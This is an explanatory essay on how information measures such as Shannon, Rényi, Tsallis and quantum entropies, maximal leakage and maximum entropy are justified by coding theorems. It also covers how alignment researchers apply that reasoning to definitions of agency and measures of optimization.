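The quantum states for those sequences span a small part of the space of all possible states, and the state of the N photons lies almost entirely within it. The encoder therefore checks only whether the whole block is in this part. It almost always is, and checking barely disturbs the photons. The block then fits into about 0.60N qubits. At a lower rate, the space is too small, and the recovered states almost never match the originals when N is large.

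Relative entropy has several quantum versions, because the order of multiplication can matter for quantum quantities. Rubboli and colleagues report that in 1991 Fumio Hiai and Dénes Petz showed that one of them, published by Hisaharu Umegaki in 1962, gives the error exponent for telling two quantum states apart, as ordinary relative entropy does for two distributions. For the Rényi versions, at least two different quantum formulas each give the correct exponents for some problems, so the tasks don't justify choosing just one.

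### Entropy below zero

Conditional entropy also gives the rate for a compression task. Suppose Alice holds a message X and Bob holds a related message Y. Preskill explains how Alice can send X to Bob using only about H(X|Y) bits per letter, without ever seeing Y. They agree in advance on a random assignment of all possible messages to bins. Alice sends the number of X's bin, and Bob looks in that bin for the one message that is plausible given Y. David Slepian and Jack Wolf discovered this method.

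The quantum conditional entropy, S(A|B) = S(AB) − S(B), can be negative. Two entangled particles can be in a completely known joint state, with entropy 0, while each particle by itself is completely random, with entropy 1 bit. The conditional entropy is then −1 bit. Csiszár lists positivity among the properties that people have used as axioms for entropy, and it is hard to see what a negative uncertainty could mean.

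In *Quantum information can be negative* (2005), Horodecki, Oppenheim and Winter answered this with a task called state merging. Alice must transfer her part of a shared quantum state to Bob while preserving its correlations with everything else. They can exchange unlimited classical messages, and only qubits are counted. When Alice and Bob share many copies of the state, the fewest qubits needed per copy is the conditional entropy S(A|B). If this is negative, they need no qubits and gain entangled pairs, each of which they can later use to teleport one qubit.

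| What Alice and Bob hold | Conditional entropy | What merging takes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has a random qubit, Bob has nothing | 1 | Alice sends one qubit |
| Two qubits that agree when measured, without being entangled | 0 | Alice measures hers and phones Bob with the result |
| A perfect entangled pair | −1 | Bob prepares a copy himself, and they keep the pair |
| An entangled pair with a 1% chance of a phase error | −0.919 | Alice sends ordinary messages, and they gain 0.919 perfect pairs |

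In the last row, the joint state has the entropy of the 1%-heads coin, 0.081 bits, and Bob's half has an entropy of 1 bit. From a thousand such pairs, Bob can obtain the full state and the two parties still keep about 919 perfect pairs.

The merging rate does not count the classical messages Alice sends, but she needs them. Horodecki, Oppenheim and Winter (2005), in *Quantum state merging and negative information*, prove that their minimum rate is a quantum mutual information. The correct answer to the merging problem is the quantum conditional entropy, which can be negative, so an axiom requiring conditional entropy to be positive would have ruled it out.

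Other physical theories can lack such a task. In *Entropy in general physical theories* (2009), Short and Wehner define an entropy for any theory that has states and measurements. It reduces to Shannon's entropy in the classical case and von Neumann's in the quantum case. But they prove a coding theorem for only some theories, because compression requires a notion of size and a set of allowed operations. In one hypothetical theory, with correlations stronger than quantum mechanics allows, their first version of conditional entropy can rise when an observer gains information.

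### How long a formula can wait

Umegaki's formula was 29 years old when its theorem was proved, and von Neumann's was 68. Campbell's result for Rényi's formula came sooner, about four years after Rényi's best-known paper on the subject. The lack of a known theorem is therefore weak evidence that none exists, particularly for a recent formula.

The tasks also differed from what the inventors had in mind. Von Neumann did not develop his entropy for compression. According to Csiszár, Rényi became interested in generalized measures largely because he hoped to simplify a difficult proof of the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. He did not succeed, but his entropies turned out to be the answers to questions about searching, coding and guessing.

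### Starting from a task

Campbell proposed in 1966 to start from a coding problem and use it to define entropy. One chooses an increasing function of codeword length, finds the lowest average value of that function that the Kraft inequality allows, and applies the inverse function to get a length. That length is the entropy for the chosen function. This calculation allows lengths that are not whole numbers, so when symbols are coded one at a time, the entropy may be only a lower bound on what an actual code can achieve.

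Campbell then imposed two conditions on the coding problem. The entropy of m equally likely outcomes should be log₂ m, because it would be odd for the best code to give them different lengths. When codewords from two independent sources are joined, the mean length of the result should be the sum of their mean lengths. Only means based on a linear or exponential function of codeword length satisfy the second condition, and the two conditions together leave only the Rényi entropies of positive order, including Shannon's.

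This is still a uniqueness theorem, and it still relies mainly on additivity. But an objection to the additivity condition is now an objection to a particular way of penalizing codewords for their length, so an engineer can settle it by finding out what penalty long codewords impose in practice.

In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018), Issa, Wagner and Kamath started from a task in computer security. An eavesdropper sees some data Y that depends on a secret X. The designer doesn't know whether the eavesdropper wants to guess all of X, one digit of it, or something else that depends on X. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor, over all possible targets, by which seeing Y can raise the eavesdropper's chance of guessing the target in one try.

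Finding this maximum seems to require a search over every possible target, but it has a simple formula:

log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

No target U can exceed this limit, because the probability of a target value u together with an observation y is at most p(u) × max_x p(y|x). The best guess after seeing Y therefore succeeds with probability at most Σ_y max_x p(y|x) times that of the best blind guess. A target reaches the limit if it divides the values of X into many small pieces of equal probability. Every blind guess is then equally likely to be right, and seeing Y improves the eavesdropper's chance of success by the full factor.

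Mutual information can badly understate this danger. Consider two faulty systems that handle a random key of 100 binary digits:

| What the eavesdropper sees | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the key | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 10 digits, every time | 10 bits | 2^−90 | 10 bits |
| The whole key, one time in ten | 10 bits | 10% | 96.7 bits |

The two systems are equally secure when measured by mutual information, but the second reveals the entire key in a tenth of cases. Mutual information is the right measure for someone who wants to send messages through the leak with a long code, but an eavesdropper can't do this because they don't control the key.

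Issa and colleagues derived their measure first, then checked it against axioms and found that it met them. They also used it to judge encryption schemes, determined the lowest leakage a scheme can achieve, and described schemes that approach that minimum.

A definition of this kind depends on the choice of task, and other papers use different tasks. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) counts the guesses the eavesdropper needs instead of allowing only one. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) studies the original measure in networks of dependent variables, but cites several variants, including one defined separately for each observation and one with an adjustable parameter. These measures can give different results for the same system and all be correct, because they describe different attacks.

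### Dividing up shared information

Partial information decomposition tries to say how two sources, X₁ and X₂, share the information they carry about a target Y. It divides the total into four parts: redundancy R, which either source provides; the unique information of each source, U₁ and U₂; and synergy S, which is available only from both together. Mutual information supplies three equations:

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

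I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

There are four unknowns, so one part must be defined to determine the others. Some cases are easy. If the target records whether two independent fair digits differ, either digit alone gives no information about the target, but both together determine it, so S is 1 bit. For the general case, researchers have proposed several competing definitions. James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), in *A Perspective on Unique Information*, argue that the disagreement persists because the intuitions behind the definitions are incompatible.

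*Unique Information and Secret Key Agreement* (2018) uses a cryptographic task to measure unique information. Alice sees one source, Bob sees the target, and an eavesdropper sees the other source. The unique information of Alice's source is the rate at which she and Bob can produce a secret key. There are four versions of the task, in which Alice, Bob, both or neither can send public messages. A consistent decomposition requires the first two equations to give the same value of R, and three of the four versions fail this requirement.

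*An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (2020) defines synergy through a different task, as what the data's owner can reveal about the target without revealing anything about either source alone.

The two tasks give different results in a simple case, where the target is the pair of independent fair digits. In the key task, Alice's digit is already a secret that Bob knows and the eavesdropper doesn't. Each source therefore has 1 bit of unique information, which leaves no redundancy and no synergy. In the disclosure task, the owner can announce whether the digits are equal. This reveals nothing about either digit alone but gives 1 bit about the pair, so the synergy is 1 bit.

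Both answers are correct for their tasks. A coding theorem for either would establish a formula for a key rate or a disclosure limit, but it could not show which answer should be called "synergy".

### Tsallis entropy

For a = 2, Tsallis entropy is twice the probability that two independent draws differ. The source-coding theorem shows that this quantity is not the limit of compression, but Ahlswede (2006) found another use for it in *Identification Entropy*.

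In Ahlswede's task, a user cares about only one outcome and wants to know whether it has occurred. The user compares the source's codeword with the codeword for that outcome, digit by digit, and stops at the first difference or at the end. With the usual code for the four-letter source, the expected numbers of comparisons are:

| The user is interested in | Codeword | Expected comparisons |
|---|---|---|
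| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 1.5 |
| C | 110 | 1.75 |
| D | 111 | 1.75 |

If users are interested in each letter as often as the source produces it, the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1.5 + ¼ × 1.75 = 1.3125. The formula gives 2(1 − 22/64), which is also 1.3125.

Ahlswede proved that no prefix code has an average below the formula's value, and that the best code reaches it whenever all the probabilities are powers of one half. In *An interpretation of identification entropy*, Ahlswede and Cai call this an operational justification and show that a code meets the bound exactly when its average length equals Shannon's entropy.

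The achievability half is incomplete, however. For one flip of the 1%-heads coin, the lower bound is 0.04 comparisons, but every user must make at least one. For long blocks, the bound approaches 2 whatever the source. Ahlswede also showed that some code keeps the expected number of comparisons below 3 for every user, so the bound for long blocks is off by at most about one comparison.

Others have looked for a compression task that covers the rest of the family. *Source coding with Tsallis entropy* (Chapeau-Blondeau, Delahaies and Rousseau, 2011) presents a theorem in which Tsallis entropy is the lower bound on a specially generalized average length. Such results are easy to derive from Campbell's inequality. Each Tsallis entropy is an increasing function of the Rényi entropy with the same parameter, so applying that function to both sides gives a Tsallis bound. The best codes stay the same,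 but the quantity they minimize is no longer a number of digits. Rubboli and colleagues call Tsallis entropy a "pseudo-entropy" because it is not additive.

Physicists defend Tsallis entropy on other grounds. In *Senses along Which the Entropy Sq Is Unique*, Tsallis counts more than fifty entropy formulas in the literature and argues that experiments, observations and simulations of complex systems give his a special place. Supporters also point to some strongly correlated systems in which the number of possible states grows only as a power of the number of particles. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that in these systems, Tsallis entropy with the right parameter is proportional to the system's size, as thermodynamics requires, while the ordinary entropy is not.

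This argument starts from a desirable property, as Shannon's axioms do. If 1,000 particles have 1,000² equally likely states, recording the state takes 20 binary digits, which is the ordinary entropy in bits, rounded up. The Tsallis entropy, with its parameter set so that it grows linearly with the number of particles, is 1,998 in natural units. That number may be useful in thermodynamics, but it isn't the length of an efficient record of the state.

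Two papers from 2026 try to give Tsallis entropy firmer foundations. *Tsallis Entropy derived from the Chaitin-Kolmogorov Informational Entropy* derives the formula from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The paper says that a microscopic derivation had long been missing. *Information-theoretic structure for the Tsallis q-entropy in statistical physics* starts from the theorem that extends Shannon's result about typical messages to sources with memory, and proves a counterpart for a modified Tsallis entropy. Establishing a limit on compression would require a further proof about codes.

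## Other accounts of what makes a formal definition right

Physicists used the expression −Σ p log p for decades before anyone proved a theorem about codes. Csiszár traces it to the 19th-century work of Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs. *What is Shannon information?* (Lombardi, Holik and Vanni, 2015) calls the story that John von Neumann advised Shannon to name his quantity entropy "certainly apocryphal", but Shannon did acknowledge that his formula had the same form as the physicists'. The coding theorems therefore can't be the only source of the formula's authority.

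### Measuring entropy with heat

In thermodynamics, a body's entropy rises by the heat that flows into it divided by its temperature, provided the process is slow enough to be reversible. Melting a gram of ice at 0 °C (273 kelvin) takes 334 joules, so its entropy rises by 334/273 = 1.22 joules per kelvin.

Statistical mechanics, which explains heat through the motion of molecules, calculates thermodynamic entropy as −k Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible arrangement of the molecules and k is a constant that sets the unit. Melting ice increases its entropy by about 3.8 bits per molecule.

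Physicists trust the entropy formula because its results agree with measurements of heat. But those measurements don't show how many binary digits a telegram needs. Csiszár credits Shannon's theory with establishing entropy as a measure of information, which required theorems about codes.

### Choosing probabilities from partial knowledge

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed another use for the formula in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*. Suppose all we know about a die is that its throws average 4.5, instead of the usual 3.5. Many sets of probabilities fit this fact:

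| Die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fours and fives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Extra sixes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.16 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 2.33 |

Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy selects the last row. He described this choice as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and argued that choosing any other row would mean assuming something we don't know. If energy levels replace the faces of the die, and the average energy replaces the average throw, the usual rules of statistical mechanics follow. Jaynes concluded that these rules need no physical justification. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, from the Santa Fe Institute's press, credits him with showing that the entropies of physics and of communication follow from the same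 logic.

The argument still relies on entropy being the right measure of uncertainty. Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, thought this made the principle plausible but did not prove it: "why maximize entropy; why not some other function?" They set conditions on the method of reasoning instead of on the measure:

1. The method gives a single answer.
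2. The answer does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the problem.
3. Independent information about independent systems leads to the same answer whether one treats the systems separately or together.
4. Information about one subset of the possibilities leads to the same answer whether one treats the subset separately or as part of the whole.

All four express one principle: if there are several ways to solve a problem, they should agree.

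Their theorem covers a person who has earlier probabilities p and then learns some averages. Among the probabilities that fit those averages, the person should choose the q with the smallest relative entropy D(q‖p). If the earlier probabilities are all equal, this choice maximizes entropy. Using any other function to choose q leads to contradictions, unless it always selects the same probabilities as relative entropy does.

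Maximizing a quantity other than entropy can make variables depend on each other when nothing in the original information connects them. Suppose we know only that each of two binary digits is 1 a quarter of the time. Maximizing entropy gives a probability of 1/16 that both are 1, as if the digits were independent. Maximizing the rival quantity 2(1 − Σp²) gives a probability of zero, so someone who used it and then saw that one digit was 1 would be certain that the other was 0.

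Johnson and Shore (1983) corrected the proof in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*. They reported that their axioms did not imply the result for a finite list of outcomes, such as the faces of a die, and added the condition that the earlier probabilities should stay the same if new information is consistent with them.

Critics also dispute the condition about independent systems. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argued that the uniqueness proofs need unreasonably strong assumptions, and that maximizing a Rényi entropy also meets the reasonable part of the requirements. In the example, Shore and Johnson's condition requires us to treat the digits as independent merely because we know of no connection between them. A weaker condition would apply only if we already knew that they were independent. Every Rényi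 entropy meets this weaker condition because it is additive, so maximizing it for the pair gives the same answer as maximizing it for each digit separately. *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021) also reports counter-criticisms, and says that Shore and Johnson at least identified the correct goal of finding axioms for the method of updating.

Even if one accepts every axiom, the theorem justifies a different use of entropy from Shannon's. It justifies choosing the probabilities that maximize entropy, but maximizing any increasing function of entropy, such as 2^H, gives the same probabilities. The theorem therefore can't show that the four-letter source needs 1.75 binary digits per letter, because that number depends on the scale. It also doesn't guarantee that the chosen probabilities are true, since the die might really show only fours and fives.

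Csiszár considers axioms for inference methods more relevant than axioms for measures, because they directly concern how a measure is used in inference. His own axioms lead to minimizing relative entropy when the unknowns are probabilities, and to least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, when the unknowns can be negative.

One can also justify the maximum-entropy die with a code. In the last row of the table, each face is 1.449 times as probable as the one before, so the ideal codeword lengths fall in equal steps of 0.535 digits, from 4.20 for a one to 1.52 for a six. The average length therefore depends only on the average throw. It is 2.33 digits for every die that averages 4.5, including the one that shows only fours and fives. No code can guarantee a shorter average, because the die might have the maximum-entropy probabilities, and the source-coding theorem then requires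 an average of at least 2.33 digits per throw. The maximum entropy is the shortest average length that a designer who knows only the average throw can guarantee. This result passes the operational test, but it relies on the source-coding theorem.

### Does the meaning come from the theorems?

Philosophers disagree about whether the coding theorems give entropy its meaning or only describe one of its uses. Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, discusses three common readings of entropy: the limit of compression, the amount a person expects to learn from an outcome, and the average number of yes–no questions needed to identify a message. He thinks the third adds nothing to the other two. For mutual information, he considers the reading based on the noisy-channel theorem the most important. In *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory*,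 he adds that the coding theorems settle both what information is and how much of it there is. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* likewise takes code length as the main practical interpretation of entropy.

Interpreting entropy in terms of knowledge needs some care. In an example that Timpson takes from Uffink, someone's keys are probably in their pocket, but could be in any of a hundred other places. If the probability of the pocket is 90% and the other places are equally likely, the entropy is 1.13 bits. Finding the pocket empty raises it to 6.64 bits, so the person has learned something but become more uncertain. The conditional entropy is 0.66 bits, which is still lower than the original entropy, because it averages over both results of the search.

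Lombardi and colleagues raise several difficulties for Timpson's reading. The source-coding theorem concerns the entropy of the source, so on this reading the entropy of the received message would not count as information. On a perfect channel the two entropies are equal, so the equation would equate information with something that is not information. The theorem also describes ideal codes for very long messages, so it is unclear how the reading applies to short messages or bad codes. They also note that a traditional telephone turns sound into a varying current without coding anything.

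They accept that Timpson can answer by referring to what could happen. The output could be the source for another transmission, and someone could encode the telephone signal. They find this a conceptual detour, though not an inconsistent one. The drawback seems minor, because many ordinary properties also depend on what could happen. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, and a source can have a limit of compression even if nobody compresses it.

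In *A Pluralist View about Information*, Lombardi, Fortin and Vanni treat entropy as a mathematical concept with several legitimate interpretations, including one in terms of knowledge and one in terms of physical signals. They argue that these interpretations can lead to very different descriptions of the same situation.

Their example is two television sets that receive the same broadcast. Someone who watches set A learns what is on set B, so there is an informational link between them on the reading in terms of knowledge. There is no link on the physical reading, because no signal passes from A to B, and changing the picture on A would not change B.

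For example, suppose the station broadcasts fair binary digits, and each set receives them through its own 1% channel. The mutual information between the two records is 0.86 bits per digit. A person at A still cannot send messages to B, so the highest reliable rate between them is zero. But someone who has B's record needs only 0.14 more bits per digit to reconstruct A's, using Slepian and Wolf's method. The zero rate and the 0.14-bit rate are both limits of coding tasks. One can therefore accept several interpretations of the formula and still ask what task gives the number its meaning under each one.

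### Turing's definition of computation

Entropy describes a source, so it cannot measure the information in one particular book. If a source can produce only two novels, its entropy is at most 1 bit, however long and complicated the novels are. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in a single object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, which is the measure used in algorithmic information theory. This requires an exact definition of a program, which Alan Turing had supplied in 1936 without anything like a coding theorem to justify it.

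Mathematicians in the 1930s wanted to define an "effective method", meaning a procedure that a person can carry out step by step without ingenuity. Turing analysed what such a person does. The person writes symbols on paper, looks at a few at a time, and decides what to do next from the symbols in view and their current state of mind. If there are finitely many kinds of symbol and state, a simple machine can carry out the same procedure.

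In an online dialogue, Elizabeth and Alex Altair, who studies the mathematical foundations of agency, compare how Turing's and Shannon's definitions were received. Altair says that other mathematicians found Turing's description compelling. They later proved that the competing definitions were either equivalent to it or covered only part of what Turing machines can do.

Part of the Church-Turing thesis resembles a coding theorem. A patient person with enough paper can carry out anything a Turing machine does, which corresponds to achievability. The converse would be that no effective method can compute anything a Turing machine can't. Nobody can prove this the way Shannon proved his theorems, because "effective method" was an informal idea, whereas one can define error-free transmission before knowing any formula for capacity. The evidence for the converse is Turing's analysis, the agreement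 of independent definitions, and the absence of a counterexample in ninety years.

A definition can therefore succeed without passing the operational test. But Turing's definition had the advantage that others, starting from very different ideas, gave exactly the same class of computable functions. Information measures lack this advantage, because Shannon's, Rényi's and Tsallis's formulas give different numbers for the same source.

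### How alignment researchers read Shannon's success

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some alignment researchers look for exact definitions of ideas such as "goal" and "agent", and call the work of turning a confused idea into a clear one "deconfusion".

Altair thinks Shannon's and Turing's frameworks became shared when each published a definition that other researchers recognized as right, and he expects the same to happen for agency. He says Shannon gave a convincing description, including a derivation from intuitively satisfying axioms, and then proved theorems that would clearly be useful to engineers. This may well be how readers became convinced, but it gives the axioms a larger role than Shannon did. Altair acknowledges that relying on recognition has a weakness, since people can feel that their confusion has gone even when their beliefs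 make no sense. When Elizabeth asked whether research on agency had yet reduced anyone's confusion, he said it had not.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, puts more weight on axioms. He imagines a castaway who defines the information gained about a hypothesis as the increase in its probability. By this definition, astronomers lost information about Newton's theory when they observed Mercury's orbit, because the observations made the theory less probable. To avoid such mistakes, Turner advises listing the properties the quantity must have and, where possible, proving that only one formula has them. People who disagree with the result can then say which property they reject.

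His example list for information has four properties:

- The more certain an outcome is, the less one expects to learn from it.
- Information is never negative.
- A fully predictable event carries no information.
- The information from independent events adds up.

For a single event of probability p, these conditions lead to log(1/p), up to the choice of unit. For a whole source, they allow the Rényi entropies too, unless we also insist on the ordinary average. Turner uses that average, defining entropy as the expected value of log(1/p), but the conditions don't require it. The ban on negative values would also rule out quantum conditional entropy, which can be negative, though Turner's method would at least make it easy to find the property that causes this.

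John Wentworth asks instead whether a definition holds up when someone tries hard to exploit it. Suppose engineers worry that a device leaks secrets through stray radio signals. Requiring zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal signals would be too weak. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is its square, their correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can always tell whether the internal signal was 0. The mutual information between the two signals is 0.918 bits. If it were zero, the radio signal would reveal nothing about the internal signal, however clever the eavesdropper.

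Wentworth says that trust in a mathematical concept comes mainly from proved relationships with other concepts, ideally with experimental evidence as well. This is the closest of the three researchers' views to Shannon's, but it is less strict than the operational test because it does not require an exact limit.

Commenters objected that nobody can verify that mutual information is zero. If two independent fair coins are each flipped three times and both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information estimated from these flips is 0.918 bits, although the true value is zero. Larger samples improve the estimate but never establish exact independence, and a physical device almost certainly has some tiny dependence.

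Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere. If a proxy for some goal is always within ε of the true goal, maximizing the proxy comes within 2ε of the best possible result. The proxies that cause problems are accurate in familiar cases and badly wrong elsewhere. He also pointed out that engineers need not treat their systems as black boxes, because they design them. For example, no program can decide whether every possible program stops, but programmers can still write programs that provably stop.

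For mutual information, the tolerance can be calculated using Pinsker's inequality. If the leak carries 0.1 bits in total, seeing it cannot raise the chance of guessing any particular secret by more than about 19 percentage points. To keep the gain below one in a million, the engineers would need to prove a bound of about 3 × 10⁻¹² bits. So the leak need not be exactly zero, but the required bound can be far too small to confirm by sampling the signals.

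The critic replied that engineers never fully know a physical system because they have only finitely many observations of it. Another commenter agreed that a proof about the radio signal gives no protection if the device also leaks through vibrations or a magnetic connection that the designers left out of their model. He defended the definition on the narrower ground that it specifies what engineers have to prove and which assumptions the proof needs, so they know where to look for a leak.

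## Proposed measures of optimization

Alignment researchers use "optimization" for any process that pushes the world toward outcomes that rank high on some scale. Evolution is one example. Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023) describes another, in which a farmer reads a manual, drives to a shop for an oddly shaped piece of metal, and later harvests a huge quantity of corn. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) follows Shannon's theory and examines whether bits can measure the strength of this push, as they measure information.

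### The chance of doing as well by default

The best-known measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimizing. An outcome x then scores

OP(x) = −log₂ P(a default outcome is at least as good as x).

If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, the second best scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, because two of the eight, itself included, are at least as good. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. In an example from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a room that nobody touches is tidy with probability 1/2048, so a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits.

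A system can also score by luck, since a random pick from the eight outcomes averages 1.09 bits. Altair therefore prefers the difference between the scores of two states. This difference is zero if the system stays in the same state, and the differences from successive steps can be added together. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests using his measures to combine steps, because a ranking alone allows only statistics such as the median or the minimum.

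Yudkowsky's score passes the operational test for one narrow task. Suppose a searcher can only draw random outcomes from the default distribution and keep the best. If a draw is good enough with probability p, about 0.69/p draws give an even chance of success, and about 4.6/p give a 99% chance. No selection rule can reach the same chance with fewer draws, since the searcher can't keep an outcome that was never drawn. The tidy room takes 1,420 and 9,430 draws, whose logarithms are 10.5 and 13.2 bits. For a given chance of failure, the logarithm differs from the score by the same few bits whatever the score is, so their ratio approaches 1 for very rare outcomes.

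But a searcher that can reason, or improve an outcome step by step, may need far fewer than 1,420 attempts, and the calculation sets no limit on such methods. The robot, for example, doesn't tidy the room by repeatedly leaving it alone until it becomes tidy by chance.

One of Yudkowsky's early readers raised the related objection that climbing the only hill in a landscape seems easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even if both summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort of reaching it, because the same problem can be hard for one mind and easy for another. A later critic imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but their scores differ enormously.

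The same critic thought that choosing the default distribution was most of the problem. A taco is a much more likely outcome in Berkeley than in a desert. If someone else would have tidied the room half the time, the robot's score drops from 11 bits to 1, even though the robot does the same work. Counting outcomes avoids the choice but gives absurd results, because anyone could give every ordinary event a huge score by listing a vast number of ways for the laws of physics to fail and ranking them all at the bottom.

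Another objection was that an observer who knew everything would expect the robot to succeed, so nothing would ever count as optimization. Altair replied that the score measures how surprising the result would be without an optimizer, and learning about the robot doesn't change that number. He also defined optimization separately from the score, as the movement of a system's state up a ranking. The score measures how much optimization there is, just as length measures how long an object is without defining "object".

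Another participant suggested replacing the imagined default with an experiment in which only one of two identical messy rooms gets a robot. That works for rooms, but Altair's draft concedes that there isn't always an objective choice of default. If space probes all roll to the same spot, the result looks surprising to someone who knows only that they landed on a planet, but not to someone who knows they landed in a crater.

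Yudkowsky also wanted high scores to serve as evidence that an optimizer is present. A commenter pointed out that this requires an assumption about the scores optimizers achieve. If every optimizer scores at least 100 bits, an outcome that scores 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though only one random outcome in 1,024 would score that high.

### Utilities as codeword lengths

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Altair accepts this limitation. He thinks only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between gambles, while natural selection and a ball rolling downhill do not.

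*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to include utilities by scoring an outcome x by the share of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as x. If the eight outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7, the second best scores 1.11 bits. Adding a ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises that score to 2.00 bits. The post rejected this version because it depends on outcomes that never happen.

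Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connected utility to compression instead. For a utility function u, define a target distribution q and work out the ideal codeword lengths for it:

q(x) = 2^(u(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(u(x))

log₂(1/q(x)) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)) = log₂ Z − (expected utility)

In the last line, p gives the probabilities of the outcomes after some action. Since Z is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility also gives the shortest average description. For someone who wants a house, q assigns short codewords to worlds with a house and long ones to worlds with a pile of lumber.

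The left side of the last line is the average length of a code designed for q when the true distribution is p, so it equals H(p) + D(p‖q). Maximizing utility therefore means making the world more predictable, making it resemble q, or both.

The source-coding theorem gives these lengths a real meaning once q is fixed, but the preferences don't fix q. A utility function represents someone's choices between gambles, and doubling all its values leaves every choice the same. Take four outcomes whose codeword lengths match those of the four-letter source:

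| Outcome | Utility | Codeword length | Doubled utility | New codeword length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0.46 |
| B | −2 | 2 | −4 | 2.46 |
| C | −3 | 3 | −6 | 4.46 |
| D | −3 | 3 | −6 | 4.46 |

Changing the world from D to A saves 2 bits with the original utilities and 4 bits with the doubled ones. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that Wentworth's equivalence amounts to adding a constant to utility, so its bits are just units of utility. Wentworth himself had noted that every utility function corresponds to a family of target distributions, one for each scale.

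A commenter suggested that real systems choose better options more often, but not always, and that the scale could describe how strongly they favor those options. This would give the scale a meaning, but someone would still have to find its value for each system.

### Small targets and bottle caps

Alex Flint's 2020 definition, which needs no utilities, describes an optimizing system as one that tends toward a small set of states from a wide range of starting points, and continues to do so after a disturbance. Wentworth uses Flint's example of building a house. Many different piles of lumber lead to the same finished house, and moving the lumber ten feet to the left doesn't prevent the house from being built.

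A capped bottle of water is a hard case for definitions of optimization. The cap keeps the water in a small space when it could otherwise end up almost anywhere, so the cap would be a powerful optimizer if optimization meant restricting the future to few states. Flint's definition can exclude the cap because the cap does nothing to bring spilled water back. But this depends on which disturbances count, since the water does settle back into its old position if someone only shakes the bottle.

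A ball rolling into a valley satisfies Flint's definition. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by researchers on the foundations of agency, accepts such cases as optimization of an uninteresting kind. It says that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that this matters because the danger from powerful AI comes through its ability to optimize.

The page also discusses how any definition can be trivially satisfied by declaring that whatever happened was the target. Yudkowsky's answer was that naming a target must shorten the description of what happened by more than the length needed to state the target. If 30 coin flips produce an irregular pattern, saying that a mind wanted exactly that pattern gives the result a score of 30 bits, but stating the pattern also takes 30 bits.

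Flint's definition describes something to achieve, as a coding task does. It doesn't provide a number, so there is no formula to apply the operational test to.

### Conditions that lead back to expected utility

Later in 2023, the researchers behind *Towards Measures of Optimisation* turned their wishes into exact conditions. Let d be the default distribution, a the distribution of outcomes after an action, and u the utility function. They asked for a score with these properties:

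1. It is continuous in d, a and u.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number doesn't change it.
3. Adding a constant to u doesn't change it.
4. It is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. A random choice between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

Condition 6 makes an action's score an average over its outcomes, as entropy is. A further, informal requirement was that the score offer some insight beyond expected utility itself.

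The theorem says that a score meets all six conditions only if it is expected utility with a particular zero and unit. By condition 6, each outcome x has a score v(x), and the action's score is the average of v. By condition 5, v ranks all gambles exactly as u does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on utility then implies that v is u multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Condition 4 sets the constant, which leaves

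score = (expected utility under a − expected utility under d) / unit.

The unit can be the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes or, as a commenter had proposed earlier, the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution. If the eight outcomes have utilities from 0 to 7, the second best is 1.09 standard deviations above the mean.

This means that every score that meets the six conditions is a rescaled expected utility. One of these scores could still be interesting, since the unit may depend on d and u in a complicated way, and some choice of unit might be useful.

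Yudkowsky's score breaks condition 5. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits, while a coin flip between the worst and the best averages 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is lower (2 instead of 3). Altair would not count this as a fault, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how to compare gambles.

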